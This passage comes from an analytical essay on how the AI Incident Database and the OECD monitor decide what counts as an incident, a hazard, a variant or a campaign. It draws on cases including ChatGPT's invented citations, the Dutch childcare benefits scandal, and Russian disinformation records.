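The OECD's own monitor does not always follow this. In a second entry on the H1, *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing* (2025), it classifies an event that nearly injured technicians as an incident. According to the entry's AI-generated explanation, the event was a near miss, but the absence of injury doesn't change the classification. This contradicts Perset and Aranda. The damaged equipment would have been a better reason, since harm to property is enough for an incident.

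Such errors are not very surprising given how the monitor works. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that language models have sorted news events into incidents and hazards since November 2024. The models also classify each article separately, and if the results differ, the event gets the most common label. An event can therefore be labelled a hazard when one article describes actual damage but two others focus on what might have happened.

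In 2024 Paeth and colleagues expected "hazard" to become the dominant term because people who work on product safety already used it, and they wrote that they would harmonise the AIID's issues with the OECD's hazards. By October 2026 they were only loosely harmonised. Atherton and McGregor use "hazard" to explain what an issue is, and tell submitters to choose "Issue" for a hazard without a qualifying event. But they keep "issue" as the category's name and still count near harms as incidents. Renaming the category would be easy, but to match the OECD's definitions the editors would also have to move every near harm out of the incident collection.

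There is no settled standard for the two archives to adopt. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents, as the AIID does, and found no consensus definition as of July 2025. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, wrote that the AIID was still constantly refining its criteria. He also described a new bill in the US Congress, H.R. 9333, that would define hazards, failures, accidents and related terms. For now, anyone comparing the two archives has to check where each files near misses.

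### Failures known before their first incident

Suppose a Plover runs a stop sign that someone has altered and hits a cyclist, and the archive has no earlier crash of this kind. The editors would create a new incident ID. An engineer who searched only the incidents might think the weakness was new, even though researchers had demonstrated it years earlier and the editors had used it in 2022 as a standard example of an issue.

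The crash would still add to what people knew, because fooling an algorithm in an experiment does not establish that a finished car, with its maps and other sensors, will miss the sign too. This first incident would be evidence that the weakness could cause harm on the road, but the manufacturer could not reasonably say that nobody had known about the weakness.

To find the earlier warning, the engineer would have to include issue reports in the search, which the site allows. But the editors might have followed the plan for the checkpoint reports and moved the old research coverage to the new incident. The coverage's publication date would then be the main sign that the failure was known before the crash. If nobody had submitted the research to the AIID, the engineer would find it only in the technical literature.

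## Variants: the test for a repeat of a known incident

McGregor and colleagues wanted to record repeated misidentifications at the Israeli checkpoints as variants because there could be too many for the editors to handle one by one. At about 100 a day, three weeks would produce more misidentifications than all the incidents the editors had numbered by mid-November 2026. If each were a separate incident, an editor would have to write its title, description and tags, and other people would then have to investigate and classify it.

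Generative models pose the same problem on a larger scale. McGregor and colleagues thought that text generators such as GPT-3 and image generators such as Stable Diffusion were producing thousands of unreported incidents. Paeth and colleagues later wrote that chatbots with millions of monthly users can also affect thousands of people, even if the chance of a false answer is small. They also mentioned translation software, which can repeat the same gender bias for anyone who enters a similar sentence. The editors did not have time to study every such event closely, so they could either study a few or record all of them superficially.

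A variant takes less work because it is a lighter entry under the first incident of its kind. In their blog post, McGregor and colleagues also described a more ambitious purpose for variants, which was to collect many inputs that had led to harm so that the industry could use them for safety tests. They planned to begin with harmful generated text. Even the thousandth repeat is useful in a test set, though a reader of the archive would learn nothing new from it.

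### How the definition changed

The definition of 2022 and the current one have the same three criteria, with small differences in wording:

| | 2022 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| System | The same intelligent systems | The same intelligent system |
| Causes | The same causative factors | Substantially similar causative factors |
| Harms | Similar harms | Substantially similar harms |
| Kind of entry | An incident | A distinct incident |

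The biggest change is to the wording about causes. Taken literally, the old wording would exclude almost everything. Flashing lights caused both of the Heron's crashes, but the car's speed, the weather and the angle of the lights would have differed, and all of these are causative factors in some sense. "Substantially similar" lets an editor ignore such details. It also suits the evidence better, because editors mostly work from news reports, which may show that two crashes look alike but can rarely prove that they had the same cause. Atherton and McGregor don't explain the change, so these are only likely reasons.

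The new wording is, if anything, slightly stricter about harms, but Atherton and McGregor probably did not mean to change the test much. They describe the three criteria as "inherited", and elsewhere in the guide they ask only for "similar" harms and, in one place, only for "similar" causes.

### The same system

The two Heron crashes meet the first criterion, and so do two errors by the same checkpoint software. The rival Plover's crash does not, no matter how closely it resembles the Heron's. Atherton and McGregor warn editors against using "variant" as a general label for incidents in one domain, so two chatbots from different companies do not count as one system.

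It is harder to say whether an updated system is still the same system. Atherton and McGregor advise researchers not to assume that a system named in 2022 is technically identical to one with the same name in 2026, because a product can change substantially while keeping its brand name. But they don't repeat this warning in the section on variants, or say whether a new version is a new system.

Treating every version as a separate system would be accurate but mostly unworkable, because news reports seldom give a version number and many users don't know which version they used. An editor who went only by the brand name could attach a mistake from 2026 to a record from the week ChatGPT was released in 2022, although the underlying models might have little in common.

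Two existing records suggest that the editors think of a product with one brand name as one continuing system, though neither record involves the variant test. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 464*, dated 30 November 2022, is about ChatGPT giving users references to works that don't exist. One of its four reports is OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT, an earlier family of models. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1657* (2026) is about the alleged use of song lyrics to train Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. This single record covers events from September 2023 to August 2026, a period that includes many versions of Claude.

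A workable compromise would be to ask whether the maker has changed the part that failed. If the Heron's maker updates only the maps and another Heron then hits a fire engine because of the lights, the update doesn't make the car a new system. If the maker has replaced the cameras with a different kind of sensor, the car may be a new system even though it is still called the Heron. This test depends largely on what caused the failures, which an editor with two newspaper articles will often be unable to determine.

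The AIID defines an AI system so widely that it can include the people and routines around a model, which adds a further difficulty. If two hospitals use the same triage model but a nurse checks every result at only one of them, an editor could argue that these are two systems. But nearly every deployment has its own staff and procedures, so an editor who applied this argument consistently would find very few variants.

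### Substantially similar causes

McGregor and colleagues thought repeated checkpoint errors would easily pass the test for variants, because each would result from the same system, goals and technical failings and harm the same population in the same way.

Paeth and colleagues contrast two Tesla incidents in which the vehicles and systems may be the same but the causes differ. In Incident 434, a Tesla braked suddenly in a tunnel and caused a pile-up. In Incident 145, Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system, mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. Based on their description, neither incident should be a variant of the other.

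Editors often lack the information to compare causes. Paeth and colleagues note that many reports on such accidents contain no technical details that distinguish one from another. Their example is Incident 711, about a US regulator's investigation of Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. An editor with only a general account of the investigation could not tell which deaths had similar causes.

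The result also depends on how generally the editor describes the cause. "The model produced plausible but false text" accurately describes the cause of an invented reference, an invented criminal record and an invented drug dosage. At this level, nearly all factual errors by a chatbot have the same cause. A narrower description, such as a tendency to supply references even when none exist, would separate the invented reference from the other two. Atherton and McGregor do not say how specific the description should be, but they also summarise a variant as an event with the same system and "mechanism", which suggests that editors should compare how the system went wrong, not just note that both outputs were false.

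Deliberate misuse is also hard to classify, because the answer depends on what the editor treats as the cause. If two criminals use the same voice-cloning product to defraud two families, the product may work as its maker intended both times. An editor who compares the tool and the method will find very similar causes, but one who compares the criminals' plans may find two unconnected crimes.

### Substantially similar harms

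A ChatGPT user who wastes an afternoon looking for a nonexistent book has suffered much the same harm as the users in Incident 464. A Norwegian man faced a different harm, to his reputation, when ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had been convicted of murdering two of his children. He filed a complaint. The AI Incident Database has a separate record for his case, as the third criterion would suggest, even though the product had the same name as in Incident 464 and the cause was broadly similar.

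Atherton and McGregor do not say how much the severity of a harm matters. Suppose the Heron's March crash dented a fire engine and the June crash killed a firefighter. The harms are similar in kind, since both cars hit an emergency vehicle, but few people would call them substantially similar. A near harm raises the same question. If a third Heron heads for a fire engine and stops only because a firefighter drags a barrier into its path, the system and cause match, but nobody is hurt and nothing is damaged.

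An editor would very likely give the fatal crash its own number. The near miss seems a better candidate for a variant, because it almost caused the same harm as in March.

### When nobody knows which system was involved

If the system is unknown in either event, Atherton and McGregor say it is usually safer to link the two records as related incidents. For example, two families in different towns might receive calls in which a cloned voice that sounds like their son asks for bail money. The scripts are almost identical, but nobody identifies the software, so the callers may have used one product or two. An editor who filed the second call as a variant would be claiming that the same product was used for both.

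In their guide, Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to infer a system's developer from its visual style or from how widely people use its products. Editors need less evidence to link related incidents, because a shared method is enough.

An event can enter the incident collection even if the system involved is unknown, because the five-question test allows for an unknown model. Each of the two scams could therefore get its own incident number, while an editor could group repeated failures of a named product under one. Other things being equal, the archive will contain more incident numbers for unidentified tools than for equally harmful named products.

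Atherton and McGregor distinguish variants from two looser connections:

| Connection | When editors should use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Variant | A distinct event has the same system and mechanism and similar harm | The Heron's crashes in March and June |
| Related incident | The events share an actor, mechanism, campaign, legal history or response, but do not pass the variant test | The two cloned-voice calls |
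| Similar incident | Someone informally observes that two events resemble each other | A researcher compares the mistakes of two rival chatbots |

The AI Incident Database's website uses the term "similar incidents" differently from the guide. Its pages show links chosen by editors under the heading "Similar Incidents", above a list that software has compiled by comparing texts. A reader who knows the guide's terms might mistake an editor's deliberate link for an informal resemblance.

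### Different actors, different places

The variant test does not depend on who was involved or where the event happened. But in the next step of the decision sequence, Atherton and McGregor tell editors to create a new incident if an event is "meaningfully different in actors, system, mechanism, setting, or harm". Two separate events nearly always differ in some of these. The Heron's June crash happened in a different city and endangered a different fire crew, so an editor could call it a variant under the first rule or a new incident under the second.

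The order of the steps helps only a little. The editor reaches the variant question first but is told only to "consider" a variant, so an event that passes the test does not automatically become one. The decision then depends largely on how the editor interprets "meaningfully". A different street, for example, is presumably not a meaningful difference if the lights would have blinded the cameras on both streets.

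Atherton and McGregor write that editors may override the test and create a new incident if grouping repeated events would obscure distinct actors, locations, institutional responses or historical significance. Grouping can hide some of these details from readers because the variant form displayed on Incident 464 has a date, a description and a space for the system's inputs and outputs, but no title and no separate fields for the people and organisations involved. Someone looking for incidents that affected the second city's fire department could easily miss a crash recorded as a variant.

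If the June crash led the second city to ban the Heron, the case for a separate record would be strong, because the ban would be a response to that particular crash. If it led only to a repair bill, the editor could reasonably leave it as a variant. Oddly, this means the right category can depend on what happens later. The crash might be a variant in July but warrant a separate record in September, when the ban takes effect.

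The test leaves a lot to the editor's judgement. Every event has actors and a location, and Atherton and McGregor do not say how distinct these must be to matter. They also say only that a variant should "normally" satisfy the three criteria, so an event that fails one might still count as a variant. Two careful editors could therefore disagree about the June crash while both following the rules. If the editor who prefers a new incident leaves the recommended note, later readers can see which difference seemed important.

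Probably the best way to reconcile the rules is to use the three criteria to decide whether an event can be a variant, and then ask whether recording it as one would lose anything important. Most checkpoint errors would then remain variants, such as when a labourer waits ten minutes because the software does not recognise him. If soldiers detained a labourer for a month after a false match, the detention would probably get its own incident ID, because the harm is much greater and it may lead to a court case or an official inquiry.

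### A number for each variant

Because repeated events are filed under one incident, a citation to the incident's permanent page does not identify a particular event. McGregor and colleagues therefore proposed an identifier in the form NAMESPACE:INCIDENT#.VARIANT#. The namespace identifies the organisation that assigns the numbers, and the other two parts are the ordinary incident number and the variant number.

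If the Heron's March crash were Incident 2000, its variant 3 would be AIID:2000.3. Older citations would still work, because a plain "2000" would continue to mean the original incident. McGregor and colleagues included the namespace, "AIID", because they expected countries to set up their own databases. Two countries could then both have an Incident 2000 without anyone confusing them.

The editors do not appear to have adopted this format. In December 2022, McGregor and colleagues described the identifier as "planned". In the 2026 guide, Atherton and McGregor don't mention it, and ask researchers to cite the incident page and the reports they used. The variants visible on the site have a date and a review status but no number. To cite one, a researcher has to give the incident number and the variant's date, which is ambiguous if two variants under the same incident have the same date.

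### What evidence a variant needs

Incident pages in the AI Incident Database (AIID) have a section for variants. According to that section on the page for Incident 464, editors group a variant under the first reported incident instead of listing it separately, and variants, unlike other incidents, don't need a report from outside the AIID.

"First reported" is slightly ambiguous. The Japanese explanation on the AI Incident Database's *インシデント 1656* (2026) specifies the first similar incident that someone submitted to the database, so the parent incident is not necessarily the one that happened first. If the editors had learned of the Heron's June crash before the March one, the March crash would have been the variant.

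A user can submit a variant by writing a description and pasting in what they typed and what the system answered. The evidence rules for incidents are much stricter. An editor's source for a new incident record should support the essential facts and be open to the public. Atherton and McGregor prefer official documents, followed by independent reporting. They accept a first-hand social media post when it is the only direct evidence and someone can preserve or corroborate it. They advise against screenshots whose origin nobody can trace.

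The lower standard suits what McGregor and colleagues wanted to collect. Newspapers won't keep covering invented references, and the parent incident is already evidence that the system can fail this way. But a pasted conversation is easy to fake, and the editor who reviews it may have nothing to check it against. A hundred such variants would be much weaker evidence that a failure is common than a hundred independently documented cases.

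It is unclear whether the exemption is still part of the editors' rules. In their guide, Atherton and McGregor define a variant as a distinct incident and do not exempt it from the five-question test, which requires adequate evidence. An editor who followed only the guide might ask for a public source, even though users don't need one according to the site.

The exemption also makes known failures easier to submit than unknown ones. A user who sees a chatbot repeat a recorded failure can report it directly to the AIID. If the chatbot does something harmful that nobody has recorded, there is no parent incident, so the user needs a source that can support a new one. A public post might be enough, but a private conversation would not.

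### Suno, Udio and Anthropic

On 25 August 2026, the editors created three neighbouring records about complaints by music companies and musicians against AI developers. The AI Incident Database's *Incidente 1655* (2026), the Spanish version of the first record, concerns Suno, a company whose AI generates songs. Record labels and independent artists allege that Suno copied their recordings without permission to train its models. Suno later acknowledged training on tens of millions of publicly accessible recordings, but argued that this was fair use, an exception in US copyright law. The incident's date is 24 June 2024, the date of the labels' complaint.

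Incident 1656 covers almost the same allegations against Udio, another song generator. The two records have the same date and the same list of harmed parties, from Universal Music Group to individual musicians. But neither can be a variant of the other, because they involve different systems. The editors have linked them instead, as the guide recommends for events that share a mechanism or a legal history.

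The third record, Incident 1657, is less similar. It concerns lyrics rather than recordings, and the publishers allege both that Anthropic used the lyrics to train Claude and that Claude reproduced them in its answers. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 27 September 2023 because records Anthropic later disclosed showed Claude reproducing lyrics by then. Anthropic denies infringement. The incident would not count as a variant of Suno's because the system is different, and arguably also because the mechanism is partly different.

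The editors have linked the Anthropic record to Suno's but not to Udio's, possibly because Round Hill Music, a music publisher, sued both Suno and Anthropic on 17 August 2026. The editor's note for Suno also mentions Incident 1278, about ChatGPT reproducing German lyrics, but the editors did not include that incident in the links they selected for the page. Anyone looking for every connection therefore has to read the notes as well.

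Following the many-to-one rule, the editors have treated further lawsuits as additional reports within each record. Sony asked a court for permission to add 30,442 recordings to its case against Udio. When the judge refused, Sony filed a second lawsuit over 30,117 recordings. The AI Incident Database lists coverage of both the request and the second lawsuit under Incident 1656. Incident 1657 likewise includes later lawsuits against Anthropic by the music companies Round Hill and BMG.

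In mid-September 2026, the Suno record had 23 reports and two variants under review. The AI Incident Database displayed no description of either variant, so their dates are the only clue to their content. One is dated 17 August 2026, the day Round Hill sued.

If that variant concerns Round Hill's lawsuit, it would probably meet all three criteria. The system is again Suno, the alleged cause is copying without permission, and a music publisher's loss is similar to a record label's. The lawsuit less clearly involves a distinct event. Round Hill alleges that Suno used hundreds of its songs. If Suno copied them for the same training effort as the labels' recordings, the lawsuit adds another harmed party to an incident already on record.

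The editors had already attached two articles about Round Hill's lawsuit to the Suno incident as reports, along with coverage of the independent artists' lawsuits. Approving a variant for Round Hill would be hard to reconcile with those decisions, unless its complaint describes a separate round of copying, perhaps for a later model.

The other Suno variant has the same date as the incident. It could be an accidental resubmission of the labels' complaint, or a user's account of a particular song. In late August, Udio's record also had one unreviewed variant with that date.

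These submissions seem to affect the site's report counts even before an editor approves them. An entity page listed the Suno incident with 25 reports, which equals the 23 reports on the incident's own page plus the two variants. The Suno page listed Udio's incident with 23 reports, and Udio's own page had shown 22 reports and one variant. Editors may have added or removed reports in the meantime, but the simplest explanation is that the software counts variants as reports.

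### How much editors use variants

Incident 464 concerns ChatGPT giving users invented references. This must have happened many thousands of times, so the incident is one of the most obvious places in the archive to look for variants. In August 2026 the AI Incident Database showed one variant there, marked as approved. It was dated 1 January 2000, more than two decades before ChatGPT existed, and its description was mostly "Lorem ipsum" placeholder text, so somebody had evidently created it to test the form.

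Incident 1657 had no variants, and neither did the AI Incident Database record on wrong answers from Microsoft's Bing AI, another natural place for them. Including the Suno and Udio records, five incidents had no approved variant that describes a real event. Five is far too few to estimate how often variants are used across the whole archive, and a proper count would require a snapshot. Still, the category looks little used, given that McGregor and colleagues introduced it for exactly this kind of system.

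This may not be a recent change. In 2024, Paeth and colleagues called variants only a "potential way" to index repeated incidents, although the editors had announced the category two years earlier.

If editors rarely approve variants, most repeated failures must be missing from the variant lists. Some, such as court filings with invented citations, have their own incident numbers. Many more have probably never reached the editors, because the people affected did not know about the form or saw no reason to fill it in. An incident page with no variants is therefore very weak evidence that the failure happened only once.

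## Campaigns, long-running harms and harms to society: where one incident ends

To tell a new event from more news about an old one, an editor must first decide where the old one ended. This is easy with a crash, because the Heron hits the fire engine and stops. But some harms go on for years, consist of thousands of small acts, or show up only in statistics about a population, so the editor has to choose where the incident ends.

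Paeth and colleagues, in a paper published in the proceedings of the AAAI conference on AI in April 2025, describe two reasons why it is hard to decide where one incident ends. First, the timing can be unclear, because a harm may have no obvious start or end, or may be a series of events that nobody can neatly separate. Second, an AI system can harm a whole society through an effect spread so thinly that nobody can observe it in any individual.

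### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Their main example of unclear timing is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 101*, the benefits system falsely accused thousands of families of fraud, partly because an algorithm treated a second nationality as a risk factor. The incident has six reports and one date, 1 September 2018. But one of the reports, from Vice, says that 26,000 innocent families were accused, beginning in 2013. Another, from Politico, opens with Chermaine Leysner, a mother of three who received a letter in 2012 demanding she repay allowances going back to 2008.

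The editors probably chose 2018 because that is when the scandal became public. Under the current rules this looks too late. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to date an ongoing episode by the first documented harm, such as the earliest known discriminatory decision, and to use the first public report only if they can't establish an earlier date. Vice's date of 2013 would be closer. An exact date is hard to give because, as Paeth and colleagues note, nobody is sure when the algorithm became part of the process. If that happened after 2012, Leysner's letter was part of the scandal but not of the AI incident.

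It is just as unclear when the incident ended. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) still called the scandal "ongoing" months after it had brought down the Dutch cabinet. Many children went into foster care and many families had severe debts, and these harms would have continued even if the authority had switched off the algorithm. Each incident has only one date field, so the archive records these years as a single day.

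The algorithm was also only one of several causes. Amnesty International lists harsh rules, rigid interpretations of the law, ruthless recovery of benefits and obstruction of legal procedures. Officials could accuse parents of fraud over something as small as a missing signature. Some families might well have been treated the same way without the algorithm, so the but-for test is much easier to apply to the scandal as a whole than to any one family.

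### One record, thousands of records, or one with variants

A single record keeps the evidence together, and most of that evidence is about the scheme rather than particular families. It also matches the response, because the cabinet resigned over the whole scandal. Atherton and McGregor's rules allow a single record here, since a group of people can count as the harmed party when a system has made consequential decisions about them.

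The main drawback is that the false accusation of 26,000 families counts as one incident, the same as a single court filing with an invented citation. The description can't distinguish a family that repaid a modest sum from one that lost its children. A broad record can also collect reports that belong elsewhere. Two of the six reports under Incident 101, both from Wired, are about an algorithm, originally developed by the consulting firm Accenture, that the city of Rotterdam used to investigate people on welfare. This was a different system, used by a different authority for a different benefit, so it would normally have its own incident.

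If each family had its own record, a researcher could see when the accusations began and peaked, and which kinds of families they affected. But that would take 26,000 records, about fourteen times the number of incident IDs that editors had assigned by mid-November 2026. Each record would need a source for the essential facts and some reason to think that the algorithm had contributed. Editors could perhaps meet these requirements for the families that journalists had interviewed, but the archive would then leave out nearly all the others.

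As a compromise, the editors could make one well-documented family the incident and list others under it as variants, each with its own date. Many would probably pass the variant test, though not all. The classification notes on the incident describe the model as self-learning, so it may have changed over the years. Having to repay an allowance also isn't obviously similar to losing custody of a child.

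The editors also can't add variants to the record as it stands, because a variant has to be a distinct event and every family is already part of Incident 101. They would first have to narrow the incident to one family, and the archive would then have no record of the scandal as a whole.

The single record seems the best of these options, ideally with an earlier date and without the Rotterdam reports. The editors had made neither change by mid-November 2026, when the Japanese version of the page, the AI Incident Database's *インシデント 101*, still had the same date, the same six reports and no variants.

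### Campaigns and the events inside them

Atherton and McGregor explain in Version 2 of the guide that editors may give a campaign and an event within it separate incident IDs.

A campaign qualifies for its own record if it is a bounded operation, which usually means that the sources describe the same actors, tools, targets and objective. A smaller event within it qualifies for a separate record if editors can document it independently and it has its own useful date, victim, location, mechanism, consequence or response. One report can support both records. Editors should state what each record covers and link the two as related incidents, so that nobody later treats one as a duplicate of the other.

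Atherton and McGregor also forbid editors to create smaller records merely to have one for every post, image, transaction or target. Without this limit, the conditions would exclude very little, because an event needs only one of the six features, such as a date, which every post has. The decision therefore depends mostly on whether a separate record would help people find the event.

One way to judge whether an event in a campaign is a separate incident is to ask whether someone might look for it without knowing about the campaign. If a fake video of a minister forces her to issue a denial, people may well search for that video, but hardly anyone will search for one of the hundreds of accounts that reposted it.

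### The Russian disinformation records

The archive's records on Russian disinformation are a good test of this rule, although the editors created them before Version 2.

The broadest example is the AI Incident Database's Incident 602, on Russia's reported use of AI to erode Western support for Ukraine. In a note, its editor calls it a "catch-all" for journalism that describes events in "more overarching than discrete ways". Paeth and colleagues explain that journalists often merge many small events into one large story and leave out the details that editors would need for separate records. Incident 602's seven reports include articles on a Twitter bot network, disinformation in Hungary and the Kremlin's plans for AI. The incident is dated 2 October 2023, but three of the reports are from 2022.

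Incident 602 doesn't fit the current definition of a campaign very well. The reports have no common operator more specific than the Russian state, and no fixed period or target country. According to the note, the record can hold reporting on issues as well as incidents, which makes it more like a collection of reports than a record of one event. The collection is useful because the reports might otherwise have no place in the archive, but it counts as one incident, just as a single robotaxi collision does.

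The AI Incident Database's *Incident 585* has much clearer limits. It concerns an alleged campaign in Latin America and names the organisations behind it, including Structura National Technologies and the Social Design Agency. According to the US State Department, local writers composed the stories and the Russian companies used chatbots to amplify them on social media. According to the note on Incident 602, the editors kept Incident 585 separate because of its "distinct and interesting nature". The new rule provides a better reason, because this campaign had its own operators, region and method.

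The two records could be linked better. In August 2026, the only related incident editors had selected for either page was about a YouTube network promoting Alberta's secession from Canada. The note on Incident 602 mentioned Incident 585, but Incident 585 had no note, so a reader who started there would not have learned of the broader record.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 755* covers a single fake story. In July 2024, a purported deepfake video falsely suggested that Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, had bought a luxury car. CBS News found that it had received millions of views. The story easily qualifies for a smaller record because it has a named victim and a traceable first appearance, and several news organisations investigated it individually. The database dates the incident to 3 July, though one of the incident's own reports traces the story to a French-language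 website on 1 July.

The editor's note on the Zelenska deepfake points to two campaign records other than Incident 602. The closer match is Incident 701, about John Mark Dougan, a former Florida sheriff's deputy who received asylum in Russia. He reportedly used tools such as ChatGPT to create more than 160 fake news sites. Three of the five reports on the Zelenska video are also among the 36 in his record, which the rule permits.

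Those 36 reports also cover a fake story that President Zelenskyy had bought Hitler's car and a deepfake of a woman accusing Kamala Harris of running her over. Each has a named victim and drew its own press coverage, so an editor could argue that each deserves its own record. The rule excludes a record for every post but doesn't specify how finely to divide a campaign.

The campaigns also overlap. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 734* covers an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, which tested ten chatbots with 570 prompts. The chatbots repeated Russian disinformation from Dougan's network in about a third of their answers. Three of the four reports on this audit also appear in Dougan's record. The records for Dougan, the audit and the Zelenska video list 45 reports in total, but only 39 different ones.

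The other record named in the note on the Zelenska video, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 968*, has a different problem, which is its date. It covers the Pravda network, which allegedly flooded the internet with false stories so that chatbots would repeat them. Nobody knows exactly when the wider network started, so the editors chose 24 February 2022, the day of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and rightly noted that the date is approximate. But NewsGuard published its findings about the chatbots' answers in March 2025. A chart of incidents by date therefore places this one nine months before the release of ChatGPT, whose users are among the alleged victims.

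### Harm that appears only in statistics

In their 2024 paper, Paeth and colleagues wrote that the AIID indexes harms to society as incidents, though these are perhaps the hardest to analyse and compare. They gave the example of Incident 348, about YouTube's recommendations after the 2020 US presidential election.

The incident is based on a study from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP), which recorded YouTube's suggestions as participants clicked through a sequence of recommended videos. According to CSMaP's *YouTube More Likely to Direct Election Fraud Videos to Users Already Skeptical*, YouTube recommended an average of 12 videos about election fraud to participants who doubted the election's legitimacy, compared with 4 to those who didn't. Paeth and colleagues thought it unclear whether the recommendations had directly harmed any individual, but they saw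 a considerable danger to society if polarising political discourse counts as a harm in itself.

In the 2026 guide, Atherton and McGregor write that aggregate studies should be classified as issues when they report a pattern without identifying particular cases. A statistical disparity stays an issue until someone can identify the incidents behind it.

Part of this is only a difference of emphasis. Atherton and McGregor still count harm to social systems, and their new labels for harmed interests include "Epistemic integrity", which covers cases where people become less able to know or verify things. The Dutch scandal would still be an incident, however large its effect on society, because the authority made traceable decisions about identifiable families. The exclusion of aggregate claims also does not apply to a claim that describes a bounded episode.

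For a study that shows only a pattern, though, this is a change of rule. Paeth and colleagues described a practice of accepting society-level harms as incidents even when no injured individual could be identified. An editor who follows the new guide would start from the opposite default. Atherton and McGregor do not list this among the changes in Version 2, so they may regard it as a clarification. They also wrote the earlier paper with three others, so the difference probably doesn't reflect a disagreement between two separate groups of editors. The AI Incident Database has long described its criteria as a "growing rule set", and this may be one of the additions.

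The new default makes the incident collection more consistent, but it can exclude real harm. Suppose a study finds that after a video app changes its feed, the number of users per 10,000 who skip a vaccination rises from 100 to 110. If the study is sound, the change caused about ten more people to skip it, but nobody can tell which ten. For any one of the 110, there is only about a 9% chance that the feed made the difference, so the answer to the but-for question is that this person would probably have skipped the vaccination anyway. An editor who considered the 110 one at a time would reach the same answer for each and never record the harm.

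The guide's wording still seems to allow the editor to treat the change to the feed as a single bounded episode that harmed a group of users. If the study had compared heavy and light users of the app without linking the difference to any particular change, the editor would probably have to file it as an issue.

### Incident 348 after the new guide

In late November 2026, eight weeks after the date of Version 2, the AI Incident Database still listed *Incident 348* as an incident. The record had three reports, all about the same study, and no editor's note. Its harmed party was "YouTube users skeptical of US election results". This is weak evidence about how editors will apply the new rule, because the record is older than the rule.

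If someone submitted the study today, an editor could reasonably argue that it describes an incident, because the platform was real and the researchers recorded actual recommendations to an identifiable group. The case for harm is weaker. The study counted videos that YouTube recommended, and it would take further evidence to show that these changed anyone's beliefs or damaged the election. An editor following the new guide would therefore more likely file it as an issue.

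The case for counting the chatbot audit in Incident 734 as an incident is even weaker. NewsGuard counted replies to its own test prompts, and Atherton and McGregor presume that errors confined to testing are not incidents. An editor could keep the record if there were evidence that ordinary users had received and relied on similar answers. The archive lists at least two aggregate studies as incidents, but a similar study submitted now might not add to the incident count.

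### How twelve acts become one, three or twelve incidents

An invented example shows how much these choices can affect a count. Suppose one group of criminals clones the voices of people's grandchildren and uses them to ask for money. They defraud two pensioners in Portugal in 2027, four in Spain in 2028 and six in Italy in 2029. The editors could reasonably consider three boundaries:

| Boundary | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | Total incident IDs |
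|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The whole campaign | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Each country | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Each victim | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 |

The harm is the same in every row. But if the editors record the campaign as one incident and date it by the first fraud, the problem seems to disappear after 2027. If they create an incident for each country, it seems stable, and if they create one for each victim, it seems to triple in two years.

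Atherton and McGregor's rules would probably exclude the last option, unless each victim's case had something that made it worth finding separately. The rules allow either of the other two. A single record makes sense if one investigation uncovers the whole operation, while separate records are better if the police in each country document and respond to their own cases. The editors could also create a record for the campaign and one for each country, which would give four incident IDs and count every fraud twice.

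The chart would be even more misleading if the editors changed what they counted partway through. If they counted victims in 2027 and 2028 but countries in 2029, the yearly figures would be 2, 4 and 1. The chart would show a 75% fall in 2029, even though the number of victims rose by half that year.

Under version 2, separate records for events within campaigns will add incidents to the archive's totals, while filing aggregate studies as issues will keep some out. It is hard to guess which effect will be larger.

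Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates without a measure of exposure, such as miles driven or questions answered. Even with such a measure, the counts would still depend on where editors draw the boundaries between incidents. A researcher who wants a trend line would do better to choose a unit, such as victims or campaigns, and recount the records in a snapshot by that unit. To know how much of the rise in the Stanford AI Index's figures from 2024 to 2025 reflects more harm, someone would have to check whether the editors divided up campaigns the same way in both years.

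## Whether a new incident number means a new failure mode

Counting victims or campaigns instead of records would measure harm better, but it would not show how many different ways AI systems go wrong. The basic failure behind court filings that cite invented cases has changed little since 2023, but the editors have kept giving it new incident numbers.

### Invented citations in court

In Roberto Mata's injury lawsuit against the airline Avianca, his lawyers filed a brief that cited at least six decisions that did not exist. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had used ChatGPT for research and said he had not known that its content could be false. In an order of 4 May 2023, the judge called the situation an "unprecedented circumstance", and he later imposed a $5,000 fine. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 541* has 58 reports on the case.

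The Mata case may have been unprecedented for the court, but the database already had a record of the same failure. Incident 464, in which ChatGPT gave users references to works that don't exist, has a lower number and is dated five months earlier. The Mata case added a new setting and a more serious consequence.

Even the legal setting may not have been new with Mata. The AI Incident Database's *Legal integrity* page lists Incident 1138, in which lawyers in a Johannesburg defamation case reportedly relied on judgments that ChatGPT had made up. That incident is dated 1 March 2023, two months before Mata. But Mata's date is that of the judge's order, which came after the brief. Atherton and McGregor now tell editors to use the filing date when the defective filing is the event, so it is unclear which case should come first.

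The archive has at least fourteen incident IDs for court filings with citations that an AI tool invented or is suspected of inventing. The filings include one to Norway's Supreme Court and a brief by lawyers for Mike Lindell, the businessman behind MyPillow. Two of the newest, Incidents 1658 and 1813, appear on the AI Incident Database's *AI-assisted legal research systems* page.

Other trackers divide such cases differently. The OECD's *US Lawyers Sanctioned for Submitting AI-Generated Fake Legal Citations* (2025) is a single entry that covers several lawyers, including some in California and New Jersey. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* covers only this kind of failure, and mainly lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material that an AI system made up.

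### When nobody names the tool

Each filing has its own court, parties and date, so it can easily qualify for its own incident number. The variant test normally requires the same system, and lawyers often don't say which one they used. Atherton and McGregor warn editors not to infer the developer from a law firm's clients.

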